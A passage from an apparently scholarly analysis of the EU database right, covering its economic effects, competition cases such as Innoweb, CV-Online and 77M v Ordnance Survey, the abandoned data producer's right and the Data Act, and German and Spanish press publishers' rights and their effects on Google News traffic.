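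The comparison cannot show how many databases American firms would have produced with a right like Europe's, and they might have produced more. The United States also has advantages unrelated to database law. It is a large market with one main language, and databases are mostly local products. In 2013, 7,045 of the American entries covered North American data, while only 92 of the EU's did. A publisher of court decisions in Portugal has far fewer potential customers than one in the United States. American publishers can also freely reuse the federal government's own documents, because copyright does not cover them.

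These advantages explain why the American industry is larger, but they existed both before and after 1998, so a right that worked should still have narrowed the gap. Instead, the gap stayed the same until 2002 and then widened. If the right had a large effect, something else must have held Europe back by about as much at the same time. This is possible, but nobody has identified such a cause.

American database producers have some protection even without a database right. Fisher and colleagues list contracts, trade secrets, unfair competition law, trespass and computer crime statutes among the means that American firms use, along with copyright for databases that are at least slightly creative. The American experience is therefore evidence about whether producers need an exclusive right in addition to these protections, not about what happens when they have none. The question was much the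 same in Europe, where producers also had contracts and technical barriers, and in several countries unfair competition law.

Switzerland would make a closer comparison. It is surrounded by countries with the right, shares a language with each of them and relies mainly on unfair competition law. When the Swiss government consulted on copyright reform in 2015 and 2016, nobody asked for a database right, according to an interview by Fisher and colleagues. But this is evidence about demand for the right, and comparing production would require Swiss figures from before and after 1998. South Korea has a similar right that lasts only five years, which could help show whether fifteen are necessary.

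Britain's departure from the EU is not a clean test either. Since 2021, British firms no longer get the EU right in new databases, and EU firms no longer get protection in Britain for theirs. But Britain kept its own version of the right, so British producers are still protected at home, where most of their customers are likely to be. A drop in British production would be hard to attribute to the lost protection abroad, because trade, migration and investment rules changed at about the same time.

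### How large an effect could have gone unseen

The two official readings of the 2018 figures differ. Fisher and colleagues thought it an "inevitable inference" that no positive quantitative effect could be attributed to the right, and they suggested that the Commission consider abolishing it. The Commission wrote that the right continued to have "no proven impact" on production and urged caution because the evidence was so limited. An unproven effect may still exist, so concluding that there was none would require data good enough to have revealed one.

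The Gale figures vary too much to show whether the right had a small effect. If it had permanently raised European production by 5%, the increase would have been about 155 databases on the 1998 total of 3,092. That total rose by 993 in the following three years and fell by 990 in the three after that, for reasons nobody has established, so an increase of 155 would not be noticeable. If the right had doubled the number of databases, however, the increase would have been very hard to miss, especially in comparison with the American industry, which was growing without such a right.

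The figures therefore provide strong evidence against a large effect but almost none about a small one, whether positive or negative. The right could have prevented some databases from being made, because anyone combining material from other databases now needs permission to take a substantial part of each. Onsrud reports that Maurer's interviews and the early court cases pointed to new barriers of this kind. If the right led to 200 new databases and prevented 150 others, a directory would show only the net increase of 50.

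The evidence is firmer for databases that are by-products of another business, since football leagues and racing authorities kept producing their lists after they lost protection in 2004. Europe has had no comparable change in the law for databases that firms build to sell. Those databases are also the most likely to depend on protection, because their makers have no other business that needs the data.

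Fisher and colleagues proposed requiring owners to register their databases to obtain the right. They expected this to limit protection to makers who were motivated by it. Registration would produce a reliable count, which neither evaluation had. It would be less useful for finding the databases that depend on the right, because a producer who would have built its database anyway would also fill in a form and pay a fee to get the extra income.

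A small increase in production would not be enough to justify the right. If the right raised production by 5%, then for every database it added, about twenty would have existed anyway. The right would let the owners of those twenty charge more and refuse permission to use them. The added database would have to be worth more to the public than what the public lost through higher prices and fewer uses of the other twenty. It might be worth that much if the right had made possible a few unusually expensive and valuable collections, but neither evaluation identified any.

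## Whether the database right entrenched incumbents

The database right is most dangerous to competition when only one firm can supply the data. Only the operator of a toll motorway, for example, can supply records of who drove on it last week. If the operator holds a right in those records, it can charge what it likes for their use or refuse permission altogether. It gains most from refusing when a newcomer wants to offer a service that the operator also sells. The newcomer cannot count on the right expiring, since regular updates to the database can renew it.

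The Directive's safeguards do little for such a newcomer. The newcomer cannot gather the facts elsewhere, and although it may take insubstantial parts of the database, the European Commission notes that a patchy dataset is of little use to someone who wants to analyse the whole. In its first evaluation, the Commission wrote that the right "comes close to protecting data as property".

Established firms may also benefit from uncertainty about who has the right. The right depends on investment, and outsiders can't tell what a firm spent on a database by looking at it, the way they can judge whether a painting is creative. In *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*, the legal scholars Derclaye and Husovec give the example of a list of flight connections. An airline that creates the list to sell its flights has no right in it, but a company that buys the same list may have one, because buying data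 can count as obtaining them. They worry that firms could slow down their competitors by claiming rights over datasets. A start-up that receives such a claim has to pay, rebuild the data at its own expense or risk a lawsuit that depends on the other side's accounts. The claim could therefore protect an incumbent even if a court would eventually reject it.

### What the Commission found in 2018

In its 2018 evaluation, the Commission found no evidence that the right significantly interfered with competition, and no significant case of "data lock-up", in which an owner withholds data that others need. The reasons it gave were that the Court of Justice's 2004 rulings had left most data that a firm creates itself outside the right, and that owners relied mainly on contracts to control access.

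Users in the online survey seemed to confirm the second reason. When they considered using a database, they worried much more about its price and contract terms than about restrictions under the Directive. The Commission inferred that price and contract terms would matter just as much without the Directive.

This inference is hasty. An exclusive right affects users mostly through higher prices, so customers who complain about the price may be complaining about an effect of the right. The right also strengthens technical barriers, because EU law forbids breaking digital locks on protected databases but, according to the Commission, not on unprotected ones.

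In the Commission's public consultation, 63.5% of users who gave an opinion thought that the Directive's costs outweighed its benefits, and 19.2% thought the opposite. But when users described their own experience in the online survey, 48% reported no additional costs from the right, 13% reported moderate costs and nobody reported high costs.

The most relevant cost for competition is the cost of finding, obtaining and using alternative data that the right doesn't cover. This was the largest specific cost in the survey, and 19% of users called it moderate. But the survey would have missed the firms that suffered most. A company that dropped a planned product because it couldn't get the data never became a database user, so it had little reason to fill in the questionnaire. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with the Directive, according to Fisher and colleagues, and could hardly have blamed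 it for their difficulties.

Fisher and colleagues judged the database right more harshly than the Commission did. Communia's *Database Directive Study* quotes them as saying there is evidence that the right "causes problems". Many of the people they consulted saw the right as a barrier to innovation because it made reusing research and public data slower, more expensive or impossible. These are real losses to users, but they don't show that established firms kept out competitors.

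### Reaching people who signed nothing

Owners told the Commission's researchers that they use contracts to deal with their customers and need the database right against everyone else. If a publisher sells a database to a bank on condition that the bank keeps it to itself, and the bank passes a copy to a start-up, the publisher can sue the bank for breach of contract but not the start-up, which promised nothing. The database right lets the publisher stop the start-up too. Owners were especially worried about web-scraping, the automated copying of websites, and 32% of database makers reported high or moderate benefits from protection against third parties. Owners also said that copying was expensive to prove once somebody had reformatted the data or merged them with other material.

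The database right threatens a newcomer more than a contract does because it covers copies of copies. If owners had only contracts, a newcomer could look for someone who held the data lawfully and was free to share them. The database right rules this out. In the William Hill case, the Court of Justice held that taking data indirectly can infringe the right just as taking them directly can.

A contract binds fewer people than the database right does, but it can forbid more. *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) was a dispute between the airline and a website that compared air fares. Ryanair had no database right in its flight data, because it created the data in running its own business, but its website's terms of use prohibited commercial copying. The Court held that the Directive's freedoms for lawful users apply only to databases that the Directive protects. Ryanair could therefore impose contractual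 restrictions that the owner of a protected database could not.

If the database right covers a website's list of 10,000 flights, a lawful user can take 50 of them for any purpose, whatever the terms of use say. If the right doesn't cover the list, the terms can forbid taking even 50, but they bind only people who have accepted them. In that case, someone who gets all 10,000 flights from a travel agent that never accepted the terms breaks no contract and infringes no database right.

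The effect of the Ryanair ruling depends on whether national courts treat a website's terms as binding. In 2016 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to enforce the terms in the manual of an unprotected database. Most of the people Fisher and colleagues consulted thought the Ryanair ruling had done harm, though barely noticeable so far, and wanted lawmakers to reverse it. The ruling shows that excluding sole-source data from the database right does not by itself open the data to competitors. But firms could impose such contract terms before the Directive existed, so the database right did not cause them.

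### Search engines for cars and jobs

Some of the clearest conflicts have involved services that search other companies' databases. In the Netherlands, Innoweb ran a search service for second-hand cars, and Wegener owned one of the advertising sites it searched. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, described the service in his opinion in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). A user entered one request, and Innoweb translated it in real time for each site's search form, merged duplicate results and linked to the original advertisements.

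In *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013), the Court held that Innoweb was re-utilising all or a substantial part of Wegener's database, although users still had to visit Wegener's site to read a full advertisement. They no longer needed its home page or search form, so Wegener risked losing the income that was supposed to pay for the database. The Court thought Innoweb's service came close to the kind of "parasitical competing product" condemned in the Directive's preamble.

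Sellers could also have advertised elsewhere, so Wegener was not the only possible source of the advertisements. A new advertising site could have approached the sellers directly, though it would have struggled to attract them before it had buyers. A search service doesn't have this option, because its purpose is to cover the sites people already use. The right is therefore most restrictive for services that make established databases easier to compare. Szpunar considered the ruling very protective of owners and pointed out that the Court could have seen the service as simply automating searches anyone could make by hand.

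The Latvian case gave the Court a chance to reconsider. CV-Online ran CV.lv, which presented itself as the country's largest job site. Melons ran a search engine that regularly copied several job sites onto its own servers, let people search them all at once and linked to the original advertisements. CV-Online sued Melons but did not object to Google doing much the same, and had added hidden labels to its pages to help general search engines. CV-Online also owned a job search engine that competed with Melons. Szpunar thought CV-Online's real purpose in suing might be to keep Melons out of that market.

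The Court agreed that Melons was extracting and re-utilising the database. But it held that CV-Online could forbid this only if Melons's conduct put the recovery of CV-Online's investment at risk, and that national courts must also consider the interests of users and competitors. CV-Online argued that employers paid it according to how many people visited its site, and that Melons was drawing visitors away. Szpunar considered this loss hypothetical. Only CV.lv had the full advertisements and a way to apply, so employers had little reason to leave. The Court left the decision to the judges in Riga.

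Suppose a job site costs €1m a year to run and earns €1.5m, and a search engine reduces its income to €1.3m. The site still recovers its costs, so on a strict reading of the ruling it cannot stop the search engine. It could if its income fell to €0.9m. This reading brings the law closer to the economic case for the right, because it would no longer protect the extra profit on a database that already covers its costs. However, the Court did not say how large the risk must be, and one passage of the judgment refers simply to depriving the owner of income meant to cover its investment, so a national court could still find infringement even if income fell only to €1.3m.

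Derclaye and Husovec expect the new test to help innovative services that do owners little harm, but not services that put the investment at serious risk, however useful they are. After the ruling, a Swedish court found against a parking app that had handled the whole transaction itself instead of sending customers to the original seller. In December 2021, by contrast, a Dutch court rejected a claim to a database right in the official company register because the government would have covered any loss, so the register's operator had taken no risk. That decision helped firms that resell company information, and it concerned the kind of data that nobody but the operator can supply.

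Competition law can also limit the database right, but only narrowly. A dominant owner's refusal to license a database can be unlawful if the data are indispensable and the refusal blocks a new product that people want, has no justification and would probably exclude all competition in a neighbouring market. Szpunar wanted courts to deny the database right to an owner that abused its dominance in this way. The Court said only that competition law continued to apply. Derclaye and Husovec consider competition law slow and limited, and recommend compulsory licences, or compensation instead of a ban, for useful services that still infringe the right.

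### A rival to Ordnance Survey

The British company 77M wanted to replace an existing database, whereas Innoweb and Melons sent their users on to the original ones. 77M said it had spent more than £500,000 on Matrix, a list of addresses in Great Britain with their exact coordinates, according to Managing IP's *Case preview database rights at play as Ordnance Survey in court*. Ordnance Survey, the state-owned mapping agency, sold a similar list called AddressBase. In the High Court of Justice's *77m Ltd v Ordnance Survey Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Birss noted that the agency's licence terms would have made it uneconomic for 77M to compete with AddressBase. So 77M built its list of about 28 million records from at least 18 other datasets, and in 2016 it asked the court to confirm that this was lawful.

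Some of 77M's data came from Scotland's land registry, which had supplied the central point of each plot of land, derived from Ordnance Survey's detailed map. 77M used each point to find the nearest one in another dataset that it was free to use, and put only that second point into Matrix, so no Ordnance Survey coordinate reached customers by this route. The judge recognised that "in economic terms what OS is trying to stop is Matrix". He nevertheless held that copying the registry's points into a computer's working memory was extraction, because 77M had done it on such a large scale.

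77M also used millions of addresses from the Land Registry for England and Wales. Most of the text had originated with Royal Mail, whose address file 77M had paid for. But the Land Registry had taken most of its addresses from AddressBase. GeoPlace, a joint venture between Ordnance Survey and local government, had already checked those addresses against council records, and it spent about £6m a year, mostly on maintaining the checked list. The judge held that the checking gave GeoPlace a database right in the collection, and that 77M had infringed it even though it had got the addresses from the Land Registry.

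77M won on some points. 8 New Square's *77m Ltd v Ordnance Survey Ltd [2019] EWHC 3007 (Ch)* reports that 77M's licence covered its use of some land boundary data. 77M could also use 480,000 addresses that it had downloaded by hand, because British law has an exception for data on public registers when the body that keeps the register permits the use. That exception could also have protected what 77M did with the rest if its licences from the two land registries had covered it.

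Ordnance Survey had also acted outside court. In September 2015 one of its employees contacted the Land Registry about the addresses the Land Registry was selling to 77M, and the Land Registry stopped supplying them. The judge was sure that the employee had caused this, and found that the Land Registry had broken its contract. He did not hold Ordnance Survey responsible for the breach, because he doubted that the employee had known of a continuing duty to supply, and Ordnance Survey did not see the contract until 2017.

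This is the best example of a database right working in an incumbent's favour, because an established supplier used it against a direct competitor, partly over data that never appeared in the competitor's product. But the judge also described GeoPlace's spending as exactly the kind of investment the right was meant to protect. If every competitor could use the checked addresses without paying, GeoPlace might find it harder to fund the checks. However, councils and emergency services need accurate addresses, so the public sector would probably have paid for much of the work without the right.

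The right didn't create Ordnance Survey's position either, since that rests on surveying that began in the 1700s. The judgment didn't necessarily put 77M out of business. According to UKAuthority's *High Court narrowly backs Ordnance Survey in address wars case*, the company said afterwards that it could still produce a version for which it would owe no royalties. Another address-data case went against a competitor. Kangxin's *IDDQD and Royal Mail v Codeberry* reports that the judge treated a download of at least 5.3% of a database as substantial, far below the 20% to 50% that other national courts have required.

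### What the shortage of cases means

The Commission called the case law on the right "peculiarly limited". Derclaye and Husovec count eleven Court of Justice cases on it in a quarter of a century, four of them decided on a single day. The Commission also mentions just one complaint, which it received in 2005 and later closed. The lack of other complaints is weak evidence about competition, because the Commission was discussing how member states put the Directive into national law. A firm that couldn't get data would more likely have gone to a court or a competition authority.

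There may be few cases because the right does little harm, as the mild answers in the user survey suggest. Owners may also seldom think of using it. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Ruling flags risk facing data licensees* calls it "a forgotten IP right". Or owners may get what they want without going to court. 77M could afford to build a product and then fight an eight-day trial. A smaller firm might have withdrawn after the first lawyer's letter, and there would have been no judgment to count.

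The cases that reached court are not a representative sample, but in the disputes over racing, football, tolls, cars and jobs, the defendant was using the owner's data to offer its own service. Critics had expected the right to threaten downstream businesses of this kind. The football leagues and the racing authority lost their cases, while Wegener and the German toll company won.

A count of lawsuits and warning letters that identified both parties would show whether such disputes are typical. The Commission relied mainly on consultations, case law and the Gale directory, which cannot show market shares because it counts databases, not sales. In 2019 the UK Government admitted that the right's benefits and costs were "not currently well-quantified", but chose to keep the right after Brexit. Even good market-share figures would need careful interpretation, because the high fixed cost of a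 database favours large firms with or without the right.

Whether the right entrenched incumbents across the database industry is therefore largely untested. Severe and widespread harm seems unlikely, because some users would probably have reported high costs, but the Commission's evidence cannot rule out harm to firms that never entered the market. The right clearly can block a competitor in individual cases, as happened to Innoweb and 77M.

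The mild overall record is also that of a narrower right than the one lawmakers wrote in 1996. If the Court of Justice had counted the cost of creating data as investment, football leagues would hold the right in their fixtures, and Ryanair could probably have claimed it in its flight data and used it against a fare-comparison site that had never accepted its terms. Even the narrower right covers some sole-source data, such as the German toll records, and Fisher and colleagues report doubts that the 2004 rulings can prevent every such monopoly. A 2022 study for the European Commission still found no serious obstacle to sharing machine-generated data, but warned that this might change as the data became more important to AI and other new products. A right in AI outputs would have to reward the cost of creating them, so it could not include the main limit that has kept sole-source data outside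 the database right.

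## The EU's refusal of property in machine-generated data

In January 2017 the European Commission suggested a "data producer's right", an exclusive right in the data itself, as one of six ways to get more use out of the data that cars, farm machinery, factory robots and energy meters record. Most lawyers thought that the existing database right did not protect such data, because machines create it rather than obtain it. The EU never adopted the data producer's right. In 2023 it passed the Data Act, which gives users access to the data from their devices and excludes that data from the database right.

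### What the right would have covered

The Commission's definition of machine-generated data included sensor readings and anything "created without the direct intervention of a human by computer processes". The right would have covered such data only if they were anonymised or not about an identifiable person. Its holder could have licensed the data and sued anyone who used them without permission. The copyright scholar Hugenholtz pointed out in *Data Property* (2017) that this right went much further than the database right, because the data would not have had to form an organised database or require a substantial investment. It would have covered readings from a cheap digital weather station, for example.

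The Commission suggested giving the right to the owner or long-term user of the device. A farmer who leased a tractor would have held the right in its soil readings, and the tractor's manufacturer would have needed permission to use them. The Commission also considered exceptions for manufacturers that had to monitor the safety of their products, for public authorities and for publicly funded scientists.

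Much of this design came from the legal scholar Herbert Zech. His *A legal framework for a data economy* proposed a short-term right for whoever ran the equipment at their own economic risk, whether a company or a consumer. The right would have restricted only commercial use. It would have protected the recorded signs but not the facts behind them, so a competitor could have put its own thermometer next to the first one and recorded the same temperatures. This safeguard works only for measurements that somebody can still take, which rules out past temperatures.

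### The case for tradable data

The usual economic argument for an exclusive right, that it encourages production, played little part in the debate. According to the European Commission, the aim was more to make data easier to trade than to encourage people to produce it. The economist Wolfgang Kerber (2016), in *A New (Intellectual) Property Right for Non-Personal Data?*, reports that even Zech, the right's best-known defender, rejected the argument that companies needed a right before they would produce data. In the earlier notation, he accepted that N was generally above C.

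Zech mainly wanted to create markets for data and to divide the benefits of data fairly and efficiently. A haulage company might refuse to sell its lorries' engine readings to an analyst because the contract would not bind a competitor who obtained a leaked copy. An exclusive right would bind the competitor too, and would let the company show the readings to a buyer before agreeing a price without losing control of them. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Data ownership in the context of the European data economy* likewise proposed a new right, arguing that existing ones did not protect data adequately.

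Supporters also wanted the law to settle who owned the data. If everyone knew the first owner, they argued, buyers would know whom to ask, and the data would go to whoever could use them best. Zech, in *Building a European Data Economy*, added that courts could judge contracts against the law's choice of owner, so that a car maker could not simply take the data back in its terms and conditions. He saw a precedent in the rights of database makers, record producers and press publishers, which also go to whoever bears the economic risk. But he left open whether the EU should create the right, and acknowledged that most comments on it were critical.

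Hugenholtz traced the political demand for a property right in data to the car industry and to a fear that large American companies were taking valuable European data. Günther Oettinger, the European Commissioner who championed the right, called data the "gold of the future". Germany's main industry federation opposed the right. Its members included many of the companies that were supposed to benefit, so its opposition is some evidence that they could manage without it.

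### The case against

Kerber argued that companies can usually profit from data without an exclusive right because they can keep the data secret. A publisher has to release a book to sell it, and then others can copy it. Google and Facebook, by contrast, collect data about their users and use it to sell targeted advertising without handing it over. Much machine data also costs almost nothing to produce, because it is a by-product of some other activity. Kerber conceded that some data might be expensive to produce, but saw no general shortage that a property right would fix.

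Kerber was more cautious about trade in data. He accepted that contracts do not bind third parties, but thought that technical restrictions could often prevent copying. According to the early studies he cited, data markets were growing slowly because of low demand, incompatible formats and a shortage of skilled staff, not because of a lack of ownership. Nobody had yet comprehensively studied how well these markets worked. In a 2017 study cited by Hugenholtz, the Commission's own research centre took legal uncertainty more seriously than Kerber did but still found no compelling economic reason for lawmakers to act.

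A company that keeps its data secret still has a reason to collect them, but nobody else can use them. Secrecy is therefore a better answer to the argument that a property right is needed to encourage data collection than to the argument that it is needed to encourage trade. Supporters expected the right to persuade such companies to sell. It might have done so, but it would also have given companies that preferred not to sell another legal means of refusing, and no country had tried such a right.

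Critics also doubted that the law could identify a single owner. Pihlajarinne and Ballardini note in *Owning Data via Intellectual Property Rights* that a machine's owner, its programmers and the person who collects the data may all have helped produce it. Looking at who invested doesn't settle the matter, because a car maker pays to develop the sensors and the driver pays for the car that contains them. Zech accepted that the problem becomes harder when machines with different owners work as a network. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017), real-time data also arrives so fast that it may be impossible to say exactly what the right covers.

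The data producer's right would also have overlapped with existing rights. Hugenholtz gives the example of a film shot with a digital camera. Because the camera is a sensor, its owner could have claimed a right in the data that make up the film, surprising a producer who thought the rights were settled. Limiting protection to the recorded signs would not have prevented this overlap, because anyone who copies the file also copies the film. The new right could also have blocked the copying for research that copyright and the database right allow, unless lawmakers had repeated every exception.

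The critics' main worry about competition was that exclusive rights would strengthen manufacturers. Zech quotes the legal scholars Hornung and Goeble, who warned that lawmakers might be tempted to give the right to traditional German car makers to protect them from losing importance. The Commission's version favoured the owner or user of the device, but the right would have been transferable, so a car maker could have asked every buyer to sign it over. An independent garage would then have needed the car maker's permission to use the data, even if the driver wanted to share them. Zech hoped courts would strike down such terms, but they could have done so only where they had the power to review the contract.

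The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a German research centre, preferred giving device users a right of access that they could not sign away. The user could then take the data to another company while the manufacturer went on using them, because any number of people can use the same data at once. *Data access and control in the area of connected devices* (2018), a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also opposed any ownership of data and recommended rules on access.

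### The official findings of 2018 and 2022

In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission considered what would follow if the database right spread across the data economy. This could have happened without new legislation if more courts had followed the German motorway case. Car industry representatives told the Commission that car sensors raised a similar issue, and companies that maintain cars or make accessories need the sensor data.

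The Commission expected the most harm from sole-source data, which the holder of the right could withhold or overprice. The public gains most when as many people as possible analyse the data, provided that openness doesn't stop anyone from collecting them. The Commission also doubted that the right would go to the best owner, because whoever takes the risk of investing in a dataset may not be the one who can do the most with it. In its public consultation, 54.4% of respondents thought the Directive was not fit for an increasingly data-driven economy.

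These were predictions, since the right had not spread in this way. The Commission concluded that the right's narrow scope was avoiding problems, but wanted to keep monitoring it. An industrial robot may sort data while recording them, which makes it hard to separate creating data from obtaining them. The Commission also thought that data that are now a by-product could become a company's main business. This would weaken Kerber's argument. If a manufacturer sells tractors at a loss because it expects to earn the money back from their data, losing control of the data could affect its decision to invest.

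The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment for the Review of the Database Directive* (2022) used an online survey, interviews with businesses and a workshop with legal experts to compare options for machine-generated data. One option was to count the cost of generating data as an investment, which would have brought the data under the database right. This would have ended the argument over whether such data is created or obtained, and might have encouraged some companies to publish their data. But courts would have had to decide which spending on a machine counted as spending on its data.

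Another option was to exclude machine-generated data from the database right and give data holders a weaker protection against unfair use, modelled on trade secret law. In theory this could have encouraged sharing, but the study found no evidence that it would, and noted warnings that even a weaker protection might discourage people from using the data.

Survey respondents rated simply excluding the data highest among the options. Most thought it would make the law clearer, and they expected large benefits at no extra cost. A few of the businesses interviewed worried that companies would guard their data more closely, but most survey respondents did not expect this. Respondents also expected exclusion to increase companies' revenue from databases, though one would expect that revenue to fall if it depended on the right. These are opinions about the future, so they are weaker evidence than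 the leagues' continued production of fixture lists after 2004.

### Article 43 of the Data Act

Under Article 43 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, the database right "shall not apply when data is obtained from or generated by a connected product" or a "related service" within the Act's scope, "in particular in relation to Articles 4 and 5". Because the article covers both obtained and generated data, the distinction between the two, which had occupied the courts since 2004, no longer matters for data within its scope.

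A connected product is a device, such as a car, tractor or smartwatch, that records data about its use or surroundings and can transmit them. A related service is software the device needs for one of its functions, such as an app that controls a thermostat. Article 4 lets users obtain the data from their devices, and Article 5 lets them have the data sent to another company. A driver can therefore ask a car maker to send engine data to an independent garage, and the car maker cannot use the database right to refuse. Data from the on-board devices in the German motorway case would probably now fall under Article 43 as well.

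The exclusion has limits. The duties to share cover raw data and data that a company has cleaned enough to use, but not the conclusions it draws from that data through further investment. A company might still claim the database right in a collection of such conclusions. According to the 2022 study, databases that mix machine-generated data with other material are common in some industries, and Article 43 does not specify how to treat the rest of such a database.

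Even without the database right, manufacturers can keep some control over their data. They design the devices and can invoke trade secrets in some circumstances, and users may not use the data to develop a competing connected product. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Data Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. One change would give manufacturers more room to withhold trade secrets that might reach countries with weaker protection.

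Article 43 could eventually provide the evidence that the debate lacked. If companies needed the database right to invest in sensors, that investment should fall in Europe now that they cannot claim the right. Little more than a year has passed, however, and because the duties to share data began at the same time, it would be hard to tell which change had caused a decline.

### Sensor readings and AI outputs

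The Commission's 2017 definition of machine-generated data would arguably have covered many AI outputs, because a computer process creates them and a person who types a short request may not be intervening directly. Article 43 of the Data Act mostly does not apply to them, because a company that generates a dataset on a rented server is not collecting it from a connected product. The ordinary rules of the database right therefore still apply.

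Several objections to the data producer's right also apply to AI outputs. Another page of text, like another sensor reading, costs very little to produce. The model developer, the application maker and the user can all claim a part in it, just as the car maker, the sensor maker and the driver can with engine data. The overlap of rights that Hugenholtz identified would recur whenever a person edited an AI-generated video, because one party could hold copyright in the creative choices and another a right in the generated material.

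The argument about access to facts is weaker for AI outputs. Sensor data are often sole-source data, because nobody can measure a past event again. An AI-written lease is much easier to replace, because a competitor can generate one with another model. A right in a single lease would therefore do little harm to competition, unless it covered similar leases that others generated independently.

Kerber's argument from secrecy also applies only partly to AI outputs. A company can profit from engine readings without showing them to anyone, but it cannot sell an AI-generated song without letting people hear it, and then they can copy it. Most AI outputs are also made on request rather than as by-products. The economic case for protection is therefore somewhat stronger for an expensive AI output that its maker has to publish than for sensor data. Kerber's argument applies almost unchanged to a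 training dataset that a company uses only in-house.

On the other hand, counting extra AI outputs may overstate their value to the public. An AI-generated picture can replace one that a photographer would have sold, whereas another soil reading displaces no one's work. If a right led companies to generate 1,000 more pictures and photographers to take 300 fewer, the public would gain at most 700 pictures and lose some human work that it might have preferred.

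## The press publishers' right in Germany, Spain and the EU

While the plan for a data producer's right was failing, press publishers won an exclusive right of their own. Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets a publisher decide whether online services, such as search engines and social networks, may use its newspaper, magazine or news site. Copyright already covered the articles. In 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who had advised on the Latvian job-site case, said that the new right instead protects the investment in a publication and gives publishers no monopoly over the news itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026) summarises his opinion.

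The dispute behind the right was mostly about services like Google News, which shows headlines from many outlets, each with a link, a few sentences and sometimes a photograph. Publishers complained that many readers look at the previews and never click. Google replied that its links bring publishers readers they would not otherwise have. Both can be true, and the balance may differ between a well-known national daily and a little-known local site.

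Germany and Spain passed laws before the EU did. An important difference between the three laws is whether a publisher can grant permission for free.

| Law | Who has to pay | Can publishers waive payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | Search engines and aggregators that use more than links and brief excerpts, at a negotiated price | Yes |
| Spain, 2014 | Sites that post links with excerpts from news articles | No |
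| EU, 2019 | Online services that reproduce press publications or make them available, if the publisher charges | Yes |

### Germany's two weeks without previews

In June 2014 VG Media, a consortium of more than 200 German publishers, sued Google and other aggregators for showing excerpts and preview images without permission. Its members included Axel Springer, which had lobbied hard for the law. Google refused to pay and changed its terms. A German publisher that wanted full previews now had to opt in and give up payment. If it did not, Google would show only the short excerpts that the law let it use for free. VG Media's members refused to opt in, and on 23 October Google cut their excerpts and removed their pictures. On 5 November Axel Springer and other members gave in and granted Google a free licence.

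Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, estimated that the company had lost nearly 40% of its traffic. Independent estimates are much lower. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) compared German outlets with French newspapers, for which Google had changed nothing, using desktop visits measured by the firm SimilarWeb. In the published version, daily visits fell by 8% at Axel Springer's outlets and did not change significantly across all the outlets that held out. Axel Springer was accusing Google of abusing its power, so it had a reason to publicise a large loss. But two weeks is too short to show how far visits would eventually have fallen.

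Calzada and Gil suggest that Axel Springer lost visits partly because its competitors had opted in. Suppose five newspapers cover the same city. If all five refuse Google a free licence, readers see five bare headlines and no paper loses ground to another. If only four refuse, the fifth has the only picture on the page and gets more of the clicks. Each paper does better by agreeing, whatever the others do, so Google gets its licences for free and the right to refuse is worth little to a publisher whose competitors will agree.

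Lawmakers had wanted to make aggregators pay for news, but Google, the largest, paid nothing, while its smaller competitors had to pay for the content or stop using it. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, report that no other aggregator received a free licence, and that GMX, Web.de and T-Online cut back or closed their news services from August 2014.

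### Spain's compulsory fee

Spain's law made the fee impossible to waive so that publishers could not undercut one another. Without that rule, some publishers could have made exclusive deals with Google and put the rest at a disadvantage. AEDE, an association of newspaper publishers, had lobbied for the fee. Another publishers' association opposed it, and Spain's competition authority wanted several changes.

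Although the law prevented publishers from giving their material away, it could not make Google use it. Google News carried no advertising, so closing it would lose Google little direct revenue. Google shut the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, about two weeks before the law took effect, and several smaller aggregators also closed. AEDE and other associations then urged the government to negotiate with Google, and some large publishers said they would give up the payment.

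To measure how the closure of Google News in Spain affected Spanish newspapers, Calzada and Gil compared visits to them with visits to foreign newspapers before and after it. In the published version, they found that daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%, that outlets with fewer visitors lost more, and that there were signs advertising revenue had fallen. In their 2016 draft, visits fell by 8% for the higher-ranked half of outlets and by 13% for the lower-ranked half.

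Athey and colleagues had browsing records for individual users of Microsoft products. They matched each Google News user with a non-user who read the same amount and kinds of news after the service closed. Both then had the same ways of finding news and made the same choices, so the researchers assumed they had the same tastes. Any difference in their reading before the closure should therefore be due to Google News. In the 2,317 matched pairs, Google News users had viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites.

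The gain went almost entirely to smaller outlets. At the 20 largest publishers, total page views did not differ significantly with and without Google News. It had increased their article views by about 20% but reduced their home page views by about 14%, because its links took readers straight to the articles. Smaller outlets had 26.3% more page views with Google News than without it, so they lost just over a fifth of their page views from these readers when it closed.

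The two studies' overall results are similar in size but measure different things. Athey and colleagues' 10% applies only to people who had used Google News, while Calzada and Gil counted everyone's visits. If Google News users did a quarter of all news reading and then read 10% less, total traffic would fall by 2.5%. Calzada and Gil's estimate also depends on how they allow for different trends in Spain and France, and ranges from 11% to 20% in their draft. The loss to the whole industry may therefore have been well below 8%, unless Google News users had also been sending many other people to the same articles.

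The finding that smaller outlets lost more is better supported, because two different methods produced it. Separate evidence also suggests that aggregators send readers on to publishers. Chiou and Tucker found that when a contract dispute led Google News to remove Associated Press articles, 28% fewer of its users went on to news sites, compared with users of Yahoo News.

Larger newspapers had been the law's main advocates, and it hurt them less than it hurt their smaller competitors. They may even have gained from the closure, since much of publishers' advertising revenue comes from home pages. Calzada and Gil found signs that advertising revenue fell, which suggests otherwise, but their finding concerns outlets in general, not the largest ones.

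An exclusive right normally leaves a producer earning at least as much with the right (W) as without it (N). A small Spanish outlet could have ended up with W below N, because it lost readers, received no fee from Google, and could not legally offer its excerpts for free to win the readers back.

Former Google News users read less breaking news, less hard news and fewer stories that their favourite outlets covered poorly. They had also read a wider range of outlets through Google News. On a scale where 1 means a person gets all coverage of a topic from one outlet, reading about Catalan independence scored 0.53 through Google News and 0.80 through direct visits to news sites.

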